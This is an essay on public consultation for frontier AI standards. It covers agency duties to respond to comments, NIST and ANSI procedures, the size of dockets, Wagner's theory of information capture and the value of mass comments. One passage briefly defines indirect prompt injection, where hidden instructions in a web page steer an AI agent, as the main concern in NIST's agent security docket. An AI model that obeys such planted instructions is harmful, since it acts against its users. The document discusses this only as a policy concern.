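# Public comment on frontier AI standards when there are too many submissions to assess

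## How consultations on frontier AI standards work and when they become too large to assess

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A standard for frontier AI is a written specification of good or required practice. It might set out how developers should test a model for dangerous abilities, or what they should do when an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) gets around its controls. Some standards are legally binding and others are voluntary, but voluntary standards can still have legal and commercial effects. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) expect a voluntary federal standard to become the measure of reasonable care in negligence suits, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their conditions.

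The bodies that write these standards rarely have all the knowledge they need. Developers know how their models behave, and outsiders may know where the developers' tests fail. So standards bodies usually hold a public comment process, or consultation, in which they publish a draft or a list of questions, invite people to write in by a deadline, and revise the text based on the responses. Each document a party sends in is a submission. A submission contains claims, each of which is a single point about a provision of the draft. A provision is one requirement, permission or definition. The draft, the submissions and the body's answers together form the consultation record, which American agencies call a docket.

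All this assumes that someone can read the submissions. A small staff may not have time to read hundreds of long technical documents, many of which conflict with one another. How much that matters depends partly on whether the body is obliged to respond to commenters.

### What each kind of body owes its commenters

US federal agencies have the firmest duty to respond to comments when they make binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and then decides whether to continue with the rule, modify it or withdraw it. According to an account from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' association, a comment can say almost anything, and the agency must consider it regardless of who sent it or what form it takes. The agency must also address the significant comments when it announces the final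 rule.

The APA does not spell out this last obligation. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, it appears mostly in lower-court decisions. The Supreme Court mentioned it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*. In *Ohio v. EPA*, a 2024 case against the Environmental Protection Agency, the Court seemed to assume that failing to answer a significant comment makes a decision "arbitrary and capricious", which is a ground for setting it aside. The law firm Nossaman concludes in *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement for Agencies to Respond to Public Comments* (2024), its note on the 5–4 ruling, that a court may hold a final rule unlawful if the agency does not give a reasoned response to comments.

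Courts enforce the duty to respond to comments only when somebody sues, and the suit may well fail. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against the United Auto Workers, whose comment had raised matters tangential to an EPA proposal. EPA had replied that the union's idea fell outside the scope of the rulemaking, and the court let that answer stand. Elsewhere in the same decision, the court repeated the Supreme Court's instruction that review must be "at its most deferential" where an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments. Most provisions of a frontier AI rule would rest on such judgments. A commenter could probably force an agency to address a serious point about testing methods, but would find it much harder to persuade a court that the agency had addressed it wrongly.

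Little of this applies to frontier AI at the federal level yet. Tam's *United States*, an overview from late 2026, describes an administration that prefers voluntary safeguards and a Congress that has not passed bipartisan bills requiring audits and incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits begins in 2028. Many states have their own equivalents of the APA, so a state agency that writes detailed rules under one of these laws may well have a similar duty to respond to comments.

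The federal government does produce guidance, much of it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST posts a draft with a closing date and an email address and encourages commenters to use a template, as NIST (2026) did in October for a general handbook on information security. A current frontier AI example is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment for ninety days, from November 24, 2026 to February 22, 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. NIST also issues requests for information earlier, when it has questions but no draft.

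Neither procedure gives commenters the right to a reply that they would have in a rulemaking. The APA exempts general statements of policy and interpretive rules from notice and comment, and voluntary guidance is not binding in any case. Commenters often learn what happened to their points by comparing successive drafts. In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute (the name of its frontier AI centre at the time) released a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of foundation models. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that were in line with the group's earlier feedback. This is some evidence that the feedback had influence, though other commenters may have asked for the same changes.

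A federal appeals court has reviewed an agency's decision to close an inquiry without starting a rulemaking. According to Wilkins's opinion in *Envtl. Health Trust v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*, the Federal Communications Commission asked the public whether it should start a rulemaking on its limits for radiofrequency radiation, then closed the inquiry with an order that no rulemaking was necessary. Several groups sued, arguing that the commission had not responded to significant comments, and the court sent the matter back for a better explanation. But the commission had issued an order that a court could review, and a request for information used to develop voluntary guidance usually ends without one.

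Far fewer people get to review other federal standards. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and ExecutiveGov reports that a task group within NIST's own consortium gave feedback on them. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the start of August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the White House had kept the text confidential, so outsiders could hardly comment on it.

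On July 10, 2025, the European Union published a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes the code as a voluntary instrument that independent experts wrote in consultation with many parties. The Act lets the European Commission's AI Office invite developers, academics and civil society groups to contribute to such codes, but its article on codes doesn't explicitly give them a right to a reasoned answer. A group that thinks the experts ignored it can complain publicly, but it has no clear equivalent to the lawsuit available in the United States. The Commission also takes feedback on draft binding legal acts, and Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*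 (2026) is one such submission.

Private committees write consensus standards. In the United States, the non-profit American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits more than 240 organisations that run such committees, including the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that INCITS would develop a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, including biological and advanced cybersecurity threats. It invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. ANSI gave no date for public review of a draft.

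If the committee wants its text to become an American National Standard, it must follow ANSI's rules. Under ANSI's *Consideration of views and objections*, it must promptly consider all written views, try to resolve every objection that comes with a relevant comment, and tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. The requirement to notify each objector is stricter than the duty to respond in rulemaking, where an agency can answer a thousand commenters in one document that groups their points. The committee must also report unresolved objections to its voting members, who may then change their votes, and any substantive change to the text goes out for public comment again. NIST takes on a similar duty to respond when it acts as an accredited developer itself. The procedures in NIST (2025) commit it to answer certain written requests about a new project within 30 days of the comment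 deadline.

The ANSI duty is enforced through appeals within the standards system. Under ANSI's *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process*, an objector appeals first to the organisation that ran the committee. After ANSI approves the standard, the objector has 15 working days to appeal to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, for a fee of $1,200 that ANSI may reduce or waive for hardship. The board considers only procedure, so it reviews whether a technical objection received due process but does not decide whether the objection was correct.

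### How large the consultations have been

NIST's request for information on securing AI agent systems drew what Wallsten and Oh Lam, who summarised the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, count as over 80 substantive comments in March 2026. NIST had asked five groups of questions, many with lettered sub-questions. They covered:

- the threats to agents
- the security practices that might meet those threats
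- how to assess an agent's security
- how to limit and monitor the places where agents run
- wider matters of policy and research

The filers included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, security companies, banking associations, university researchers and California's privacy regulator. Some addressed many more of the numbered questions and sub-questions than others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, addressed twenty, while Intel addressed one.

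According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, almost all filers wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. The most common worry was indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Such agreement makes a docket easier to handle because the agency can give one answer to all the submissions that make the same claim.

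Wallsten and Oh Lam had to sort the 80 or so comments they judged substantive from a larger docket. The docket numbers in their list run as high as 532. The government's website numbers an agency's own documents in the same sequence, so 532 is not a count of comments, but it suggests that the full docket holds several times as many items as they selected.

The request for information on the US AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, more than a hundred times the number of substantive filings on agent security. The plan was a statement of national policy, not a standard, but the response shows how many people may write in when anyone can comment on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accepted comments from February 6 to March 15, 2025, and the reported total rose for some weeks afterward. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 on March 21, and *How Tech and Civil Society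 Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) still gave "over 8,000" four days later. In April the White House (2025) announced that it had published over 10,000 comments. The final file, which contains all 10,068 responses, is on the website of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research.

### Three meanings of "too many"

When people complain about too many comments, they may mean that there are too many submissions, that the submissions are too long and difficult, or that they make too many conflicting claims about a single provision. These problems grow at different rates, and extra staff help with some more than others.

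The time needed to read submissions rises in proportion to their number. If a body receives 1,000 submissions of ten pages each, and a reader needs three minutes a page, reading them all takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half forty-hour weeks for one person. Five readers would finish in two and a half weeks. On the same assumptions, the AI Action Plan responses would take one reader about 5,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years. That estimate is probably far too high, because a member of the public may well send a paragraph where a trade association sends ten pages. A mass campaign, in which one group organises many identical or nearly identical submissions, adds to the count but adds little reading if staff can recognise the copies.

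Long, technical submissions can overwhelm a body even when few people write. Reading eighty submissions of ten pages each, at three minutes a page, takes 40 hours, or one working week. If each submission is twenty pages long and technical enough to need ten minutes a page, the same eighty take about 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks. Extra readers help only if they understand the subject. For example, Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers for isolating agents, because containers share the core of the host computer's operating system. That claim takes seconds to read, but judging whether the extra isolation is worth the drawbacks requires a background in security engineering, or access to someone who has one.

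Checking proposals for conflicts is the part of the workload that grows fastest. If *n* parties each propose a different wording for one provision, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Forty proposals make 780 pairs, which take 130 hours to compare at ten minutes a pair, and that is for a single provision. Eighty proposals make 3,160 pairs, so doubling the proposals roughly quadruples the work. This work is also harder to divide than reading. If two readers take twenty of the forty proposals each, each can compare the 190 pairs in their own pile, but neither can compare the 400 pairs split between the piles, because neither has read both proposals.

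The figure of 780 is a ceiling, because staff would normally sort the proposals before comparing them. If the forty fall into five positions, only ten pairs remain. But sorting requires someone to judge whether differently worded proposals mean the same thing, and a mistake here hides a disagreement from everyone who uses the sorted list. In the agent security docket, for example, Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those who want agents to carry verifiable identities. They share this goal, but several filers in this group want their own approach to be the foundation, and whichever design NIST chose would become the default that other firms have to build against. Counting the six as one position would leave no pairs to compare, while counting them as rival designs would leave 15.

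### What makes a record assessable

A consultation record is assessable when staff have enough time and people to find each distinct claim, understand it, trace it to its author and answer it. A docket that one office can assess may therefore be too much for another. Publishing a record is not enough to make it assessable. Anyone can read the 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan request, but posting them does not bring together claims about the same point.

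NIST's comment templates partly provide such a record. The form that UC Berkeley researchers filled in for NIST's planned AI risk management framework in 2021 has columns for the organisation, the responder's name, the section of the paper, the comment with its rationale, and a suggested change. If every commenter filled it in carefully, staff could sort the rows by section and compare rival proposals for each provision, though they would still have to understand the proposals and choose among them. But the major submissions on agent security arrived as attached documents, and Wallsten and Oh Lam had to note which of NIST's questions each one addressed, often qualifying the answer with "primarily".

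A shortage of staff may limit NIST more than a shortage of comment forms. The uplift draft comes from its frontier AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in early November that the centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre will accept comments on the draft until February 22.

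## The case that excess information favours industry

An office that receives more comments than it can read will neglect some of them, and the harm falls unevenly if one side wrote most of the record. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that industry is usually that side in technical rulemaking. She developed the argument mainly from EPA's pollution rules. She defines information capture as gaining control over a regulatory outcome through burdensome communications that go well beyond what the message requires.

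In older accounts of regulatory capture, companies win officials over with campaign contributions or the promise of a job. Information capture can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it. Wagner thinks it can also happen without anyone intending it, because each party is responding sensibly to the rules of the process.

### Wagner's argument

Wagner starts from the fact that nothing limits what a party may file. The APA sets no page limit on comments, and commenters pay nothing for the agency's reading time. An appeal court, by contrast, limits a brief's length, margins and even font size, so lawyers have to pick their best points and state them briefly. Wagner calls such a requirement a filter. She takes the term "filter failure" from a 2008 talk by the writer Clay Shirky and uses it to mean the lack of any rule that makes participants sort and condense what they send.

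Parties that may later sue have good reason to submit every argument and piece of evidence they might need. Under a doctrine called exhaustion of remedies, courts generally hear only objections that the party first raised with the agency. A party may therefore permanently lose a plausible argument if its lawyer leaves it out, and including a weak one costs very little. Courts also tend to disregard general complaints, so a party that wants to preserve an objection must make it specific and attach its evidence.

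Under "hard look" review, which judges developed in the 1970s, a court checks closely that the agency considered the comments and supported its contested assumptions. Wagner also blames the Supreme Court's 1980 *Benzene* decision, which required substantial evidence for a workplace limit on that chemical and led other agencies to write detailed technical justifications. The APA requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts have sent back rules because agencies explained them too little, but Wagner knew of none that a court had rejected because the agency explained too much. So agencies write at length too, which gives outsiders even more to read. One EPA rule drew 481 commenters, and agency staff spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing their submissions.

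Groups with few staff cannot keep up with excess information. An environmental non-profit has a stake in nearly all of the three hundred or more rules EPA was issuing each year, whereas a company cares about the few that affect its own plants. As the record for each rule grows, the non-profit needs more resources to follow it. It also gets less in return, because donors and journalists take little interest in a dispute over measurement techniques. Wagner expects such groups to drop out of rulemakings, some midway through.

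Excess information leaves the agency with a record built by those who could afford the work, and with litigation threats mostly from industry. Staff working to a deadline may find it easiest to concede many small points.

Courts also make an agency take comments again if its final rule departs too far from the proposal, so agencies try to settle the difficult questions before they publish anything. This moves much of the bargaining to a stage that outsiders can't see, and agencies generally don't have to log private contacts from that period. One company official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese that he had led a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, which his company gave EPA before the agency had really started its own process.

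Wagner's main example is a rule from the mid-1990s on toxic emissions from chemical storage tanks. EPA could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. Its final rule instead requires an employee to look at the seal once a year, gives the company 45 days to repair a leak, and lets the company grant itself two 30-day extensions. Twenty-two companies and trade associations commented on the tank provisions, compared with two public interest groups and four states or state associations. The larger rule containing these provisions raised more than a hundred contested issues, and the final version ran to 223 pages with its explanation. Those pages neither explain the lenient inspection terms nor indicate that anyone objected to them. Wagner surmises that the six commenters from outside industry could not follow every issue, and that EPA may have made concessions to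 finish on time. Another possible explanation is that EPA judged that seals rarely fail.

### The air toxics study

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied a complete set of EPA rules on industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants, because one rule can't show a pattern. They followed the rules from the period before the proposal, through public comment, to the period after the final rule. They coded the index of each docket to see which groups had contacted EPA and when. They also coded the significant changes that EPA made between proposal and final rule, and tracked what happened to the rules afterwards.

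Wagner's 2010 article gives preliminary figures from her team's November 2009 manuscript. EPA recorded an average of 153 pre-proposal contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. These averages, which appear in a footnote, mean that industry had about 220 times as many contacts as public interest groups, but the main text gives the ratio as more than seven hundred. The averages cover only the contacts that EPA chose to put in the docket.

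Industry's lead was smaller in the comment period, though still large. Wagner compares the air toxics results with those of two earlier studies, Coglianese's 1994 dissertation on hazardous waste rules and a 2006 paper by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee on rules that attracted little public attention.

| Rules studied | Business | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| EPA air toxics rules (preliminary) | Commented on every rule; over 76% of comments | Commented on fewer than half; about 5% of comments, counting state and local regulators |
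| EPA hazardous waste rules, 1988–1991 (Coglianese) | Took part in 96% of rules; nearly 60% of participants | National environmental groups took part in 44% of rules; environmentalists were 4% of participants |
| Forty rules from four agencies (Yackee and Yackee) | 57% of comments | 22% of comments, counting all non-governmental organisations |

On average, EPA made more than ten changes that weakened an air toxics rule and two that strengthened it between proposal and final rule. The number of comments was the best predictor of influence. Wagner presumes that the weakening changes responded to industry's demands, but concedes that their importance "remains to be seen", since a simple count weighs trivial and serious changes equally.

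The comparison also depends on how strict the proposal was. Wagner and colleagues suggest that EPA may expect pressure from industry and propose an especially strict rule to leave room for concessions. In that case the changes would overstate industry's influence. But if companies had already softened the proposal through those 153 contacts, the changes would understate it. The preliminary figures don't show which effect was larger.

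### How well the premises hold up

Howard Learner, a lawyer who heads an environmental advocacy organisation in the American Midwest, supports the premise that parties have an incentive to over-file. His reply to Wagner, *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Learner, 2011), agrees with most of her diagnosis and warns that any party, from industry or a public interest group, will regret leaving a plausible legal argument out of its comments. Still, the legal threat behind this incentive is weaker than the doctrines suggest. Wagner herself says that most courts reviewing EPA's technical rules defer to the agency, and in Coglianese's sample only about a quarter of the significant hazardous waste rules reached written argument in court. Wagner answers that agencies prepare for the strictest judges because they can't tell in advance which ones they will get.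 That explains why agencies write defensively, but her main evidence that commenters do the same is case law, interviews and the advice that industry lawyers publish. This is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't measure how much longer submissions become.

Agencies also have more control over excess information than her account implies. Learner points out that trial judges routinely issue orders confining a case to its most relevant issues, and he thinks agencies could train their staff to manage rulemakings similarly. Agencies could also write more plainly and encourage commenters to do the same. The law already lets an agency leave minor comments unanswered, as EPA did with the United Auto Workers' tangential point. But someone must read a comment to decide that it is minor, so this rule reduces the work of answering comments more than the work of reading them.

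A harder objection is that complex subjects need long records. Wagner's definition depends on information being excessive, but she declines to say how much is too much and expects agencies to find out by experiment. To show how much specialised knowledge EPA expects of its readers, she quotes a dense passage from its rule on acrylic fibre. The passage discusses removing a toxic chemical by passing steam through the solid polymer. Industry commenters had argued that this would not work in plants using a different process, which never produces a solid polymer that can be steamed without contamination. EPA agreed. Few members of the public could have followed the exchange, but if the commenters were right, EPA would have required something impossible without it. Such a change would presumably count as weakening the rule, even though it corrected a mistake.

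The argument also assumes that poorer groups drop out, but a low share of comments does not show this, because those groups may never have planned to take part. Coglianese describes one clear case of groups leaving. On a rule about wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups filed comments, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active in the rulemaking but stayed out of the litigation, which then undercut positions they had won. The cost of a lawsuit may explain their absence just as well as the size of the record does.

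Unequal resources could produce most of the imbalance without any filter failure. Wagner lists three disadvantages that public interest groups start with: smaller budgets, more rules to watch, and less inside knowledge of how plants operate. She argues that excess information makes each of these worse, but the groups would have them even if every submission were ten pages long. She acknowledges that the participation studies do not identify the cause, and that no one can determine how much of the harm comes from information capture and how much from other weaknesses in the agencies. The correlations in the air toxics figures cannot separate the two, but comparing similar rules with and without a page limit would help.

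Learner adds two reasons to expect less exclusion than Wagner does. The first is that the internet has made information easier to obtain. Consumer groups in utility cases once fought for months over financial filings that anyone can now download in seconds. But the internet does little to make those documents easier to understand, and most of Wagner's argument concerns that difficulty. Learner's second, stronger reason is that groups with little money can concentrate on the few issues that decide the outcome and find allies inside industry. Public health advocates joined with makers of pollution control equipment to push for stricter mercury limits on coal plants, and owners of nuclear plants sided with environmentalists against coal because their plants compete with it.

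The legal scholar Steven Croley, whose 2008 book Wagner discusses at length, goes further, arguing that agencies can draw on many sources and that if one group supplies biased information, its opponents will rebut it. His case studies support him, but public interest groups had started those proceedings, and the rules were prominent. Wagner accepts that prominent rules mostly escape information capture, and her claim covers the obscure ones. When the air toxics team searched major newspapers, it found coverage of only about 15 percent of ninety emissions standards.

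Even when industry dominates the record, officials need not follow it. Learner thinks Wagner treats agencies too much like umpires, when many of them have a duty to protect the public regardless of who comments. Wagner agrees that committed staff matter, but doubts that they can resist pressure for long when only one side is likely to sue. She doesn't expect much help from the White House office that reviews draft rules either, since Croley found that 56 percent of its meetings on rules were with industry alone and 10 percent with public interest groups alone.

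Studies of who influences rules have reached different results. Yackee and Yackee found that changes to final rules tended to favour business. Marissa Golden, who studied eight rules in 1998, found that agencies resisted major changes, and that the changes they did make tended to favour supporters of the proposal over its critics. Eight rules is a small sample, and an agency may resist major changes because companies gave it their views before it published the proposal. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that business dominates participation in obscure technical rules, weaker evidence that it dominates the results, and very little evidence that excess information is the reason.

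### What carries over to frontier AI standards

NIST's templates are optional, so the absence of limits carries over almost unchanged. The incentive to raise every possible point is weaker, because a developer that comments on voluntary guidance usually has no later lawsuit against NIST to prepare for and doesn't need to preserve its arguments. Wagner says that in most settings people condense what they write because they want to persuade the reader. By her theory, submissions on voluntary AI guidance should be more selective than submissions on an EPA rule.

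Wagner also describes a case in which agencies did not face the threat of court. The Data Quality Act, which the tobacco lobby designed and Congress passed in 2000, lets any interested party file complaints of any length about the reliability of information that an agency uses. Congress and the courts declined to provide judicial review of how agencies handle these complaints. Without that review, an agency can worry less about a large volume of filings. Wagner concludes that the Act fell short of what its backers had wanted.

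Some of the incentive to submit excess information remains in other settings. A state agency that writes binding rules under one of the new frontier AI laws may face lawsuits much as EPA does. ANSI's duty to answer each objector could let a company with a large staff slow a committee with a long series of objections. And if courts in negligence cases adopt a voluntary federal standard as the measure of reasonable care, developers will have reason to argue hard over particular provisions, though not to raise every conceivable point.

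Companies' inside knowledge strengthens the case. Wagner says that regulated companies have an advantage because they know how their plants run and which controls they have already tried. A frontier developer may have a larger advantage, because outsiders can test a model once it is public, but only the developer and those it gives access can test it before release or examine the logs of earlier failures. If a developer tells NIST that a proposed safety test gives unreliable results, it may rely on unpublished evidence that other commenters cannot check.

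When a developer's submission leaves out its test methods and results, the problem is too little information, which a filter would not fix. Wagner does count secrecy as a burden that one party imposes on others, but most of her argument concerns excess, and secrecy and excess can call for opposite remedies. A strict page limit would spare NIST's staff some reading but give a developer an excuse to leave out its test methods. A longer submission that included the methods and results would serve the staff better, provided they had someone who could assess it.

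Frontier AI standards may not be obscure enough for information capture. The subject is prominent, as the 10,068 responses on the AI Action Plan show, but individual provisions may be obscure. Newspapers are unlikely to cover a dispute over whether agents should run in containers or virtual machines, and a non-profit would struggle to raise money to work on it. Wagner's argument may therefore fit a standard's technical provisions better than its general policy.

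The AI industry is also divided. Security firms may gain from strict requirements, much as makers of pollution control equipment did, and companies that want agents to carry verifiable identities are competing over whose design NIST should adopt. These rivals have the expertise and motive to expose each other's weak claims. They have less reason to challenge a claim that suits all of them, such as one that a test is too expensive for any company to run. Academics and non-profits would have to check those claims, and they have fewer people to do it.

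Wagner's point about early private contact probably applies more strongly to voluntary AI standards than her point about long comments. EPA at least had to log its contacts once it had published a proposal. The feedback on NIST's October 2026 incident practices came from a task group inside NIST's consortium. If companies settle the main choices in such a group before a draft appears, NIST could read every public comment carefully and still receive most objections too late to act on them.

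## The case for keeping the record open to everyone

People outside the private groups that shape early drafts can object only during the comment period. Defenders of an open record therefore oppose limits on who may comment and what a comment may contain. They argue that members of the public know and value things that experts overlook, and that a large number of comments can show a standards body that its draft is contentious. They also fear that a body with the power to filter comments will use it to discard criticism.

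Defenders of an open record disagree with Wagner less than it seems. She worries about submissions that run to hundreds of pages, but most letters from the public are short. A ten-page limit would constrain a trade association's lawyers and hardly affect letter writers. The defenders mainly oppose limits that would constrain letter writers instead, such as a rule that let staff set aside comments without technical content.

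### What lay comments add

Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, argues that agencies should take lay comments more seriously because Congress leaves so many questions of value for agencies to decide. Scientists can estimate how many cancers a lower limit on arsenic in drinking water would prevent, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how much risk is tolerable. Agency staff weren't elected to make that judgment either. Voters elect presidents and members of Congress, but few campaigns touch on any particular regulation, and Congress checks on agencies only occasionally. An agency can therefore learn more about what people think of a specific proposal from their comments than from their votes.

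Frontier AI standards also mix technical questions with questions of value. An engineer can estimate how often a test misses a dangerous ability, but deciding how many misses are acceptable, or how soon a developer should tell the public about an incident, depends partly on what people care about.

Mendelson thinks that agencies mostly disregard comments about values. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission set standards for infant bath seats, some commenters wanted the seats banned because a parent might leave a child alone in one. The commission did not respond to them. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed allowing jet skis in two areas of the Assateague seashore. Of the 7,600 comments it received, 7,264 asked for a complete ban there and about 170 supported the rule. The final rule discussed safety and crowding but did not address the demand for a ban. Mendelson chose these examples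 herself and calls her survey preliminary.

She also relies on a more systematic study by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the comments on three rules that had drawn a heavy response. Lay comments nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal mandate. The agencies paid most attention to sophisticated comments, such as those that showed knowledge of the statute or proposed a specific change. These comments did not always mention the concerns that lay writers raised, so an agency that reads only sophisticated comments may miss some issues.

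Coglianese (2006), in *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking*, is sceptical about mass participation but describes a case that supports keeping the record open. In 2000 and 2001 the federal agency for truck safety ran a web forum alongside its usual docket while it prepared a strategic plan. Government officials, trade associations and businesses sent 78 percent of the docket comments, while truck drivers and other individuals wrote 77 percent of the forum messages. Forum users focused more on enforcement, and docket commenters more on safety research. Coglianese cautions that some forum users might have written to the docket if there had been no forum.

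Lay commenters can also be wrong about the facts and still tell an agency something useful. In 1997 the federal highway safety agency considered letting dealers install switches that turn off airbags. The general public submitted about 600 of the 700 comments, almost all in favor of making the switches available to anyone. The agency thought these commenters overestimated the danger of airbags. As Mendelson recounts, it held focus groups, sharply restricted the switches, and added a public information campaign to correct the misunderstanding.

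The fear about filtering is harder to test, because good filtering and self-serving filtering can leave the same record. The Bureau of Land Management received more than 18,000 letters and electronic messages on its grazing rules. It said most were form letters and it had not tried to track duplicates. That may have been a sensible way to save time, but readers of the final rule could not tell how many people had written. A body can reduce suspicion by publishing every submission and explaining how it sorted them. It can then read some more closely than others, while outsiders check what it passed over.

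### How much weight numbers should carry

Mendelson doesn't want agencies to treat comments as votes, and she agrees with the courts that have refused to make agencies follow the majority. In her 2011 article, a large response is closer to a straw poll, which gives an agency reason to investigate further. She suggests five criteria for deciding when comments about values deserve special attention:

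- They are particularly numerous.
- A strong majority or supermajority takes one view.
- The issue is relevant under the statute.
- The comments are coherent and persuasive.
- They point in a different direction from the one the agency was considering.

An agency faced with such comments might commission a poll, hold focus groups, consult a randomly chosen citizens' jury or refer the question to senior officials, and would then explain its choice. Mendelson goes a little further for some decisions, such as the one on jet skis, where she thinks public preferences perhaps should have changed the result. She gives courts only a small role. A judge could require an agency to acknowledge significant views but should defer to whatever the agency replies, because judges are poorly equipped to decide how much weight a value deserves.

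Ten years later, Mendelson returned to the subject in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*. She argues that a large volume of comments can be a sign of a neglected viewpoint, a pocket of public resistance or widespread misinformation. The agency might then pause to consult the people concerned, and it should answer their comments at least briefly, though it may still decide that other factors matter more. She also points out that the APA entitles people to submit "data, views, or arguments", so an agency making a rule cannot legally refuse to consider views. NIST has no such obligation when it writes voluntary guidance. If it wanted only technical points, it could take the alternative she offered in 2011 and tell the public so.

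In a footnote, Coglianese states the opposing principle that comments are supposed to give officials information for a rational decision, and that officials should not use them to count preferences and generally don't. In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, Herz (2021) asks what duplicate comments can add if agencies are reading comments rather than counting them. Mendelson answers that they add a signal about public values, so their usefulness depends largely on how good that signal is.

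An open comment record is a poor measure of public opinion because the people who write have selected themselves. The legal scholar Stuart Benjamin has suggested polling random samples instead. Mendelson replies that polls reach far fewer people and that some of those people don't respond. The smaller number is a weak objection, because a random sample of 1,000 people normally estimates national opinion to within about three percentage points, while a million volunteers may all come from a few organisations' mailing lists. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission received more than a million comments on its media ownership rules, and 99.9 percent opposed them. Since people who were content with the rules, or had never heard of them, had little reason to write, the comments couldn't show what share of Americans were opposed, but they did show that many objected strongly enough to act.

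Floods of comments are rare. Reformers expected the internet to bring ordinary citizens into rulemaking. The best comparison in Coglianese's review of the evidence covers more than 450 Department of Transportation rules, about half from before the department put its dockets online and half from after. The median number of comments per rule was 12 before and 13 after. The average rose from 162 to 628, but only because two of the later rules each drew more than 50,000 comments. Without those two, the later average was 64. Coglianese concludes that the main obstacles to commenting are a lack of motivation and the difficulty of understanding a proposed rule, and that e-mail did not remove either of them.

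Keeping most consultations open to everyone therefore adds little work, because few members of the public comment. But this evidence ends in 2003, and a language model can now explain a draft standard to a lay reader and help them write a comment within minutes. This makes a proposal easier to understand, though it may have little effect on people who have no interest in commenting.

Even a very large number of comments may contain a manageable amount of distinct material. An EPA rule on mercury from power plants drew over 490,000 comments, of which about 4,500 were original. If each of those took three minutes to read, one person could read them all in 225 hours, or a little under six weeks of full-time work.

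### What mass campaigns have achieved

In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. They chose the EPA because it labels the campaigns it receives and posts one example of each, with the sponsor's name and the number of copies. For comparison, they took up to 20 comments per rule from companies and organisations, 417 in all.

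The researchers first looked at how EPA responded. On the rules where EPA's response documents identified individual comments, it mentioned 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the comments from companies and organisations. But it mentioned the average campaign three times and the average organisational comment 14 times. After the researchers adjusted for length, type of sponsor and features of the rule, the expected figures were three mentions for a campaign and 11 for an organisational comment. Mentions are an imperfect measure of attention. A campaign letter averages 227 words and may make one point, which EPA can answer once, while a technical comment may make dozens. The adjustment for length probably removes only part of that difference.

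Balla and colleagues then compared the changes that commenters requested with the changes EPA made on up to five features of each rule, such as its deadlines and the strictness of its limits. On average, EPA's changes matched the campaigns' requests on 26 percent of the features and the organisations' requests on 42 percent. The difference was not statistically significant in one of their three models. Regulated companies and their associations sent 81 percent of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted strict rules ran 68 percent of the campaigns. The gap may therefore reflect industry's success more than EPA's disregard for mass letters, and the researchers do not claim to have measured influence.

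Industry runs mass comment campaigns too. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* attributes 198 of the 691 campaigns in one table to farming, energy and other industries. Many campaigns are smaller than the famous ones, and Balla told Federal News Network that some consist of only a few dozen copies of a comment.

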